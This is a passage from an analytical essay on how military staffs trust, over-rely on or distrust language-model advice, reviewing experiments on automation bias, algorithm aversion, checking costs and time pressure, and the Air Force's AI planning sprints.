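| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| All three | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by nearly 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. With a mediocre model, sources are clearly the better addition. With a good model, explanations lead to more right answers overall, because the model gives many more right answers for people to accept, but people also catch fewer of its errors. That is a good tradeoff in a quiz, but a division that crosses a river once may care more about catching the occasional wrong answer than about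 average accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found that 3 of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of its explanations for right answers did. One said that Brazil has more than two thirds of the continent's people, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is about half. People agreed with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so some of the gap may reflect the questions themselves.

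### "Cognitive surrender"

In March, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) brought two pieces of research to military readers. One was *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the problem oneself.

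One study used seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

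People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates its influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average across all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those, the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

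Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which they rated at 77 percent on average, against 65 percent for those without access, although half the chatbot's answers were wrong. This result is relevant to overconfident AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone, because Shaw and Nave never had the chatbot give its wrong answers hesitantly.

In another experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. They still followed wrong advice more often than not. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the separate effects are unknown. A staff has strong motives to be right but seldom learns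 whether a particular paragraph was right.

"Surrender" probably differs little from automation bias. Shaw and Nave observed errors of commission and inferred from the low rejection rate and higher confidence that people had stopped reasoning. They also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that, under their theory, AI influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

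Defense One's summary also overstates the finding when it reports that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". In the experiment with feedback, participants rated their confidence in each answer before learning the result. They were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they did not know when it was wrong.

The other piece of research, which Defense One attributed to the Air Force Research Laboratory and the journal Cell, is a paper by Sourati and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC). USC Dornsife, a college of the university, credits the funding to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which is part of the laboratory. Sourati and colleagues published the final version as an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, a Cell Press journal. They review other people's studies and argue that LLMs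 make writing, viewpoints and styles of reasoning more alike. They ran no experiment and did not measure trust or reliance.

Dehghani told Defense One that LLM text "washes away signals about who the author is", and tone is one of those signals. For example, a chief of staff who knows that one major writes "should" only when he is worried loses that clue once the same model writes every section's text.

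### Can a commander check a plan by its reasons?

Supporters of explanations have a reasonable argument. A commander who doubts a captain's plan asks for the reasons and tests them, so a model that gives reasons should allow the same. The argument needs four premises:

1. The stated reasons include the ones on which the plan's success depends.
2. The staff can check them in the time available.
3. The staff does check them.
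4. If a reason fails, the staff changes or drops the recommendation.

A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its output, but this matters less when the staff is judging a single plan. If the plan needs a firm road and a patrol finds the road firm, it doesn't matter how the model chose the road. However, the list of reasons may be incomplete. The model has no patrol report about the road, and its explanation may leave that out. Causes matter more when the staff wants to learn from an error. If an engineer admits that he used an old map, the commander has reason to doubt his other estimates too. A model's account of its own reasoning doesn't reliably support that kind of inference.

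Checking takes time, though perhaps not too much. Kim and colleagues' participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. At two minutes each, checking forty statements in the southern plan would take 80 minutes, which a staff with fifteen hours left has time for. But this estimate covers only statements that a document can settle. Checking the farm road requires a patrol, and the division can send only a few before the attack, so somebody has to decide which reasons to check that way.

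The premise that people check has the weakest support. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got 37.0 percent of the answers right, against 24.2 percent for those who did not, so even those who checked were usually wrong. Part of this gap may exist because people who opened sources were more careful to begin with. Most people also kept an answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which counts against the last premise.

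Reasons are still useful to a staff that treats them as a list of claims and gives each one to a named officer to test. The explanation then only saves the officer the work of finding out what to check. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that transparency and past performance are not sufficient standards for probabilistic command systems. He would ask instead whether a system fits the operational environment well enough to support sound judgment. At the river, the first question would presumably be whether the system has any information about the far bank.

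### One plan in two tones

Suppose the model's recommendation for the river crossing reads like this:

> Cross at the southern site. The farm road on the far bank will carry tanks. The bridge will be in by 0400 and the tanks will be over it by dawn.

With a different instruction, the same model might have written:

> The southern site is probably the better choice, although this is not certain. The farm road on the far bank should carry tanks. The bridge could be in by about 0400, and the tanks should be over it by dawn.

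Both versions rest on the same files, which contain nothing about the road. A careful reader of the confident version should ask what supports each "will". An engineer can work out the bridging time from the width of the river and the speed of his crews. For the road, the reader should ask whether there is a report on its condition, when it was written and whether it has rained since. If there is no report, he should replace "will carry tanks" with "unknown" and consider whether he would still recommend the plan.

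The hedged version is no more informative, although it looks more honest. It expresses equal doubt about the site, the road and the timings, when only the road is a guess. A staff might reject a good plan because the text sounds unsure, or accept a bad one because the cautious wording reassures them. Readers should ask which doubts reflect a gap in the intelligence and which are only a way of writing. They should also ask what information would settle each doubt, and whether the recommendation would still hold if that information were unfavourable.

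US intelligence analysts work to a standard under which "probably" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent. An officer used to that standard may read a model's "probably" the same way, but the word has no such meaning unless somebody has compared the model's past uses of it with what happened.

A more useful version would be shorter than either and would give the engineer something to do: "No report covers the farm road. If tanks can't use it, this plan fails."

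### Officers are not the people in these experiments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from civilians answering quiz questions, medical questions or logic puzzles, often for a few dollars. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. An engineer officer reading about a pontoon bridge knows much more about the subject than those participants knew about theirs, and he is responsible for the result. He should catch more errors in his own field. But expertise gives only partial protection. Rosbach's pathologists gave up some of their own correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones, and no officer is an expert on every annex of a plan.

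The West Point cadets were both more worried and more enthusiastic about AI than the public, though it is hard to say whether this difference increases or decreases reliance. They also gave weight to a description of the adviser's testing that contained no information about its accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so an enthusiastic officer may be at greater risk of doing so than a worried one.

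Officers are probably more inclined than civilians to trust a plan too much because it has the right paragraphs in the right order. They have spent years learning that competent work looks like this.

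## Distrust after fabricated or wrong output

Suppose the staff sends its patrol in time, and the patrol reports that the farm road is a mud track. The engineer deletes the sentence about the road from the plan. The next night the operations officer gets a table of march times from the same model, and the engineer refuses to use it because he has seen the model invent a road.

Whether he is making a mistake depends on his reason for refusing the table. If the table is better than the one he will write himself, his refusal is algorithm aversion. He may instead have good reason to trust the model less, since it invented a road. Or he may expect the table to be right but think that checking it would take longer than writing his own.

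### What one error is worth

One error can justify a large loss of trust. Suppose an officer thinks a new model is equally likely to be a good one, which errs once in fifty answers, or a poor one, which errs once in five. An error is ten times as likely from the poor model, so after seeing one he should put the chance that he has the good model at 1 in 11. Correct answers restore his trust slowly, because the poor model also gives them 80 percent of the time. He needs twelve in a row to get back to even odds. An officer who loses trust after one error and takes two weeks to regain it may therefore be reasoning well.

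But if his own march tables are wrong one time in four, even the poor model makes fewer errors than he does, so he should still use it, though he should trust it less.

### The forecasting experiments

The term algorithm aversion comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* reports five studies run at the Wharton business school and online. In the first, 361 people used business students' application files to predict each student's percentile rank in their class. Some first made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

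The model forecast better than the participants in all five studies, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 percent saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. The result held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, although people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. If this difference carries over to a headquarters, a section chief would resist a model that replaces his own estimate more than his commander would.

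Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in machines faster than in humans after the same mistake. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the two groups. Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average. But the participants' forecasts were off by 27, so choosing their own over the model's was a mistake. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own were about equally confident in each (2.63 for the model, 2.66 for themselves), so part of the steeper fall in confidence in the model came from its higher starting point.

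### Do people forgive humans sooner?

Later work is divided. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes mixed evidence on whether people mistrust algorithms in general, and treats the loss of trust after a visible error as a separate finding. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which people lost trust in algorithms faster after errors, whatever the context or severity. Ignoring severity would be a mistake, because an invented road can strand tanks and a wrong unit name does not.

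With language models, people may instead prefer the machine's advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people followed an LLM adviser 83 percent of the time and a human one 65 percent. The human advisers were other participants, who probably argued less fluently than the LLM, so the gap can't be attributed to attitudes toward machines alone. A record of being right also increased the LLM's influence more than the humans'. The study compared these advisers with ones who had been right only half the time, so the result could also mean that mistakes reduced the LLM's influence more.

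Treating an engineer's error differently from a model's can make sense. If the commander corrects an engineer for briefing a bad road, the engineer will probably check the next one, while a model with no record of the correction may later invent another road.

### After a language model gets it wrong

Jones and colleagues also tested how an adviser's track record affects people's response to it. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the version of the experiment, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong on the first four. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in only some versions. On the fifth question, GPT-4.5 always contradicted the student, and the table gives the share who ended up with its answer.

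| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had always been right, though they rated it as wrong more often. With feedback they became warier, but 61 percent still accepted its answer when they were unsure of their own. Conversation seems to restore some of the adviser's influence. After four confirmed errors, a one-line message naming an answer persuaded only 6 percent of confident students, while a conversation persuaded 21 percent.

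The students were psychology undergraduates, and the instructions in the first experiment described the model only as "an advisor", so the results show how people treat an unreliable source, but not necessarily an unreliable machine. The role of feedback is probably the part that applies to a staff. A patrol can tell the engineer within hours whether the model was wrong about the road, but the intelligence section can't find out whether it misjudged the enemy's reserves until the battle, and perhaps not even then. Staff will therefore distrust the model mainly for errors that are easy to see, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

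People who see an AI tool's errors don't always overreact to them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, whereas someone who expected the same success rate and did not mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25. Bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, and people undervalued the best version most. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain some of their caution.

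Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because such errors make a tool look unpredictable, but they found no significant difference. The result is relevant to whether a botched unit name should lower a staff's trust in a march table. It should only if the two kinds of error tend to occur together, and people are often poor at predicting from one task how an AI will do on another.

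### What users say, and whether trust returns

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. About two thirds had noticed ChatGPT hallucinating. Hallucinations had not changed the trust of 49 percent, while 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a large one. About one in nine described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation, for example when a decision was important. Some 38 percent said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51 percent sometimes and 11 percent never.

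Ryser and colleagues conclude that users recalibrated their trust instead of abandoning it. That may be too generous, because unchanged trust could equally mean that people dismissed the errors. Some participants who said they always checked also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. In a headquarters, a report missing from a summary can go unnoticed that way. At least two people seem to have lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example of a hallucination. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

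A survey taken once cannot show whether trust recovers, and there is little evidence on recovery. Anthis and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that tracked trust after errors, using a system that gave multiple-choice answers. In the table above, confident students followed the always-right adviser much more often when they learned that it had been right (67 percent against 38). Confirmed successes can therefore build trust, though that adviser had made no errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Being able to modify a tool makes people willing to use it again but does not necessarily improve the result. In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, users' changes left the plans slightly worse on average.

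### What military users have reported

The earliest detailed account, Jensen and Tadross's *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (April 2023), describes a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting with Hermes, an experimental model from Scale AI. Students learned beforehand to watch for hallucinations. Hermes answered questions about doctrine very well, but Jensen and Tadross warn that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting. The team looked for hallucinations during the exercise, but the article doesn't report how many they found. Tadross worked for Scale AI, and the article argues for wider use of language models.

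Two years later, in late May 2025, the Army War College tried Scale AI's Donovan in a week-long classified wargame. Wilcox and Pfaff report that when players asked for movement times, Donovan gave guesses based on its database instead of calculating them. It did worse when the answer depended on terrain and distance, and it could not recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed this for it. Wilcox and Metcalf generalize this to LLMs, but one product in one game can't support that conclusion. Later reports describe similar errors, such as the wrong travel times in the 101st Airborne Division brigade's drafts.

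These accounts record errors but don't measure how the errors affected trust. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future experiments measure trust before and after people see the advice, which their own did not do. Players in the July 2025 wargame turned to Donovan as soon as they could, although the organisers had discouraged it, which hints that warnings have little effect.

### When checking costs more than it saves

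An officer can also decline a model's help without distrusting it much. Suppose a logistics officer needs 60 minutes to write an annex, and a model drafts one in 2 minutes. He needs 25 minutes to check the draft, and with probability p it is so bad that he must write the annex from scratch.

expected time with the model = 2 + 25 + 60p

Using the model saves time on average if 27 + 60p < 60, so the failure rate p must be below 0.55. A model that fails two times in five would still save time. If staff can recognize a bad draft after 5 minutes, the condition becomes 27 + 40p < 60, and p can be as high as 0.82.

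The result depends heavily on the checking time. An officer who has just caught an invented road may check every line, which could take 50 minutes. The model then saves time only if p is below about 0.13, so one that produces a usable draft four times in five would lose him time. He could stop using it for that reason alone, even if he thinks most of its drafts are good. Even the 25-minute estimate may be too low. In the quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues, people took about two minutes per question when they opened a source, and at that rate he could check about a dozen statements in 25 minutes.

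The calculation also leaves out errors that the check misses. Let m be the extra chance, compared with an annex the officer wrote himself, that a serious error gets into the order, and C its cost in minutes of work. The model then pays if

27 + 60p + mC < 60

With p at 0.2, the model saves 21 minutes before counting missed errors. If a missed error takes the staff ten hours to fix, the chance of missing one, m, must be below 3.5 percent for the model to save time overall. If it takes 40 hours, m must be below 0.9 percent. Another ten minutes of checking would save time if it cut the chance of the ten-hour error by more than 1.7 percentage points. Where an error could strand a battalion under fire, saving time doesn't justify the risk, and the officer should write that part himself or have somebody verify it on the ground.

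Published trials rarely provide these numbers. The Small Wars Journal account of the Command and General Staff College trial divides the AI team's two hours into one for setting up the agents and one for generating the products. It lists no time for checking the products.

### When the model changes

Wilcox and Metcalf concede that the technology has advanced since their wargames. An officer who learned in 2025 that models can't work out march times may be wrong about a newer one, particularly if it passes the arithmetic to a separate program. Some of the research is also dated, since OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4.5 model that Jones and colleagues used.

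But progress elsewhere doesn't improve the system a headquarters has. According to Wilcox and Pfaff, Donovan got no better after the May 2025 game because the programme that paid for its licences could not fund the fixes. A Marine who learned in 2023 to distrust models on distances would still have been right to distrust Donovan in 2025.

Outdated distrust is also hard to correct, because an officer who has stopped using a model doesn't see its better answers. He could keep twenty old problems from his own work, such as estimating march times for routes a unit later drove, and run them on each new version on the network where he would use it. The problems should resemble the job, because a good score on doctrine questions is little evidence that a model can estimate march times.

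Twenty problems can quickly expose a bad model but cannot establish that a model is good. A model that errs one time in ten has about a 12 percent chance of getting all twenty right. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in fifty, a captain would need about 150 correct answers in a row. Checking that many is too much work for one captain between exercises, but a staff college could do it for each new version and publish the results.

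## Time pressure and the pace of decisions

An officer who has 25 minutes to check a model's draft can decide whether the check is worth the time. With five minutes, he can only accept the draft, ignore it or check a small part of it. How often he has only five minutes depends on his headquarters' decision tempo, the rate at which it turns information into decisions and orders. Armies judge their tempo against the enemy's, because even a quickly written order is late if it reaches the brigades after the enemy has moved.

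Discussions of AI and tempo often conflate the claim that haste makes people rely on advice with the claim that faster advice makes a headquarters expect faster decisions. Researchers can test the first claim in a laboratory by setting time limits, but testing the second requires observing headquarters before and after they get the software. There is a fair amount of evidence about the first claim and very little about the second.

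### An assistant that needed watching

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an LLM assistant by CAE, a simulation and training company, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Participants guarded a simulated secure site beside a waterway with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When threats such as a lost civilian or a hostile intruder appeared on a map, participants sent a unit to investigate each one, then sent whatever units could resolve it.

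The assistant used three OpenAI models. One (o1) wrote an overall plan at the start, which took about two minutes. A lighter one (o1-mini) turned the plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds whenever the situation changed. The third, GPT-4o, answered typed questions.

The ten participants were all CAE employees, and none reported any military experience. Each completed four sessions in a varied order, with high or low demand and with or without the assistant. Low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while high-demand sessions had fourteen, sometimes several at once. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

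| Average per session | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds until first investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
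| Usability (0 to 100) | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

The assistant did not help people resolve more threats or respond faster. Under high demand, they investigated significantly fewer threats with it than without it, a difference of about two threats in fourteen. Eye-tracking data point to distraction as a possible reason. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, and they would otherwise have spent most of that time watching the simulation. They rarely conversed with the assistant, giving it about four yes-or-no replies and asking it one real question in an average session.

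Price and colleagues summarise the effect on workload, usability and trust as negative, especially under high demand, but their results support a narrower claim. The rise in overall workload and the drop in usability were small and could both be due to chance. One part of the workload questionnaire, how hurried people felt, did rise significantly when the assistant added a window of text to read. It rose most in the quiet ten-minute sessions, from 30.5 to 53.0.

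Trust was scored only in sessions with the assistant, and in those sessions people trusted it less when they were busy. That may have been good judgment. The assistant did not know where the units were, so it had little basis for saying which of several simultaneous threats to deal with first. It also made things up. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and told a participant who asked for more armed units that more were available, although there was only one.

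Price and colleagues did not report how often people followed the assistant's suggestions, so their study can't show whether haste increased over-reliance. The sample of ten civilians was also small and unrepresentative, and the task was simple, since the answer to most threats was to send a suitable unit and leave it there. A division staff with a harder problem might get more from such a tool. Newer models would probably invent fewer armed units, but someone would still have to read their output.

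### What haste does to reliance

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured over-reliance, which meant giving the same answer as an AI when that answer was wrong or inferior. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a set of rules for each patient. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Hurried participants saw a countdown for the session and another that suggested 60 seconds per patient.

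In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timers. When the AI's advice appeared before they answered, they over-relied on it 51 percent of the time without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People kept working fast in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people had timers throughout or not at all. The timers raised over-reliance on advice that appeared first, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.008). Among participants with timers, those who had to answer before seeing the advice over-relied less but took longer.

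Over-reliance did these participants little harm. They were about equally accurate whether the advice came before or after their own answer, and those under time pressure finished sooner when they saw it first. Because the AI was usually right and an inferior medicine still earned half credit, following the advice was a reasonable way to save time.

For a staff, the habit that persisted after the timers were removed may matter more than the size of the effect. In the first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely later from how people behaved in their first block, but only when that block had timers. The groups were small (59 and 41 people). Still, a commander who wants to know which officers will approve a bad draft when rushed should probably test them under time pressure.

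Time pressure can also change whether a model helps. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 Americans a task similar to staff work. Acting as city councillors, the participants read seven documents of uneven reliability about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 minutes, which was too little, or 30, which was plenty. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents, either throughout or only in the first or last third of the time, and others had no chatbot.

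With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those with access only in the first third averaged 3.80 points, against 2.75 for people with no chatbot. A point was roughly one valid argument or one reference to a document. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes, and with 30 minutes they remembered less of the documents than people with no chatbot. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they would not have noticed the loss.

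Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misreported a document, so their result shows the effect of haste when the advice is sound. For the river crossing, it suggests that a staff with an hour should consult the model immediately, while a staff with a day should read the intelligence first. The trial in which doctors did slightly better when they saw GPT-4's analysis first doesn't contradict this, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than most of them.

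### Why the results point both ways

Experiments on whether time pressure raises reliance on AI have had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure raised reliance in some conditions and lowered it in others, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. In Rosbach's study, pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short. In the CAE study, participants asked the assistant roughly the same number of questions whether or not they were busy.

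Much of the disagreement probably comes from how long the advice takes to use. Suppose an intelligence officer has five minutes to name the likeliest route for an enemy counterattack, and working it out from the map would take eight. If the model names a route in one sentence, he can read it in seconds, and accepting it is the only way to finish on time. Now suppose he has already picked a route, and the model offers two pages that take four minutes to read. He may have to ignore them to finish on time. His deadline and his trust in the model are the same in both cases.

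So time pressure should raise acceptance when the advice replaces work the person has not yet done, and lower it when the advice is one more thing to read. The alien experiments fit this, since time pressure increased over-reliance when the advice came first. The CAE study is closer to the second case, because participants could see what to do from the event messages, and the assistant's sentences were extra reading. This explanation is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways. A fair test would vary the length and timing of the advice in a single experiment. If the explanation is right, busy staff will accept short recommendations that come early, whether they are good or bad.

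### The Air Force's planning sprints

The claim about expectations starts from how fast the tools have become. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to compare software tools with people doing the same job by hand. Software teams built the tools for a single part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

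The July sprint focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines produced answers in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour.

At one minute per option, an officer would need five hours to check all 300 options for a single problem, and 100 hours for all twenty problems. The experiment's pace of 20 problems an hour left three minutes per problem, enough to check three options.

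Nobody would check all 300 options, because the tools ranked them. Whether it is enough to check the top few depends on how often they are sound. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the sprints, told DefenseScoop that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that one fix to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). If the ranking doesn't push the flawed options down, an officer who takes the top one unchecked gets a flawed plan about three times in ten. If the officer checks the top three and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is about 3 percent.

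But the flaws were probably not independent. Robert Claude, a general on the project, described them as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software picking a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloud. A tool that overlooks cloud will overlook it in every infrared option it lists, and an officer who also overlooks it can check all 300 without finding the problem.

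In the September sprint, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, such as plans for striking a target or moving aircraft to a new base. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release, that the tools took under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

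Most of the reasons for caution come from Ohlund himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure is for the best of six companies' tools, and that company had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative documents beforehand. The human participants had an hour and about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

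The comparison is therefore between the best machine and the typical human team. Henley gives no figure for the typical machine or the best team, and does not say who judged the plans. The simulation also largely left out weather, and people added its effects by hand. The July tools had got cloud wrong, so the 97 percent is little evidence of whether anyone has fixed that problem.

It is only partly known whether the tools were LLMs. The Air Force has not named the companies. Henley mentions language models as a source of possible hallucinations, and quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw none. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, Raft has announced that it took part in a sprint with a platform that included large language models. The article gives the venue of the first sprint, in April 2025, and a separate program,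 StarSage, made the decisions. The 97 percent may have come from an LLM, ordinary optimisation software or some mixture, so we can't assume it applies to a chatbot that writes a plan for a river crossing.

The sprints also provide little evidence about reliance. The July release mentions data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, but gives none of the numbers. Henley writes that operators' trust rose steadily, citing a lieutenant who was sceptical at first. The lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nobody has published how often operators accepted a plan that would have failed.

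### Does faster advice bring faster deadlines?

In May 2026 the Air Force joined several such tools into one workflow. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they finished five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. Sochia described the gain as additional taskings, but a team could instead use the 40 minutes saved on each tasking to examine the plan. A headquarters that adopts the tool will have to choose between these uses or divide the time between them.

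An experiment run to show speed was likely to count taskings, and Sochia's remark does not show that any superior has shortened a deadline. The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes another use for the time saved, which is to cut staff, mainly those who produce information, while keeping the experts able to challenge it. It warns that a headquarters that cuts too deeply becomes brittle, and recommends that the Pentagon try the change in one headquarters. Such a pilot could record how long officers had for each decision before and after the change, providing the evidence that the claim about expectations lacks.

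### The argument from the enemy's speed

Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, opens by asserting that the joint force "must make decisions faster than any adversary". People who favour handing more decisions to machines often begin there. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The side that decides faster has an advantage.
2. The enemy will use AI to decide faster than a staff that checks every recommendation.
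3. Checking is what makes the staff slower.
4. So the staff must check less, or let the machine decide.

The first premise holds when the enemy's action arrives in seconds, as an incoming missile does. In such cases a commander has to decide beforehand what the system may do on its own. The premise holds more weakly for a deliberate attack. An order issued four hours earlier gives the brigades four more useful hours to rehearse, but it doesn't get the bridge there any sooner if the trucks are still on the road.

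An enemy that makes decisions quickly may also be easy to fool. The War on the Rocks commentary reports that Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision aids partly as a remedy for weaknesses in the officer corps, and argues that this makes Chinese headquarters a good target for deception. Decoy formations and false signals could also fool an American staff that has stopped questioning its software.

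The third premise is the weakest, because many headquarters decisions are held up by something other than drafting or checking. Breaking Defense reports that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's own model. If every step took the same time, doing one of them instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 percent, though the steps surely differ in length. This objection will weaken as the Air Force automates other steps, as it intends to. But software can't give officers authority they lack. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the options for a general.

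Even where drafting is the bottleneck, faster drafting can leave time for checking. If a plan that took 19 minutes now takes one, an officer can spend five minutes checking the top few options and still finish 13 minutes sooner. Officers lack time to check only if their commanders have already used the saved minutes to take on more taskings or work with fewer officers. The law may also require some review, however fast the enemy acts.

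At the river, the staff is waiting for a patrol to reach the farm road and report. A model can't make the patrol walk faster, but if it saves the planners three hours of writing, the patrol can leave three hours earlier, and the staff can learn about the mud before the commander chooses a site.

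## Rank, dissent and authority in the headquarters

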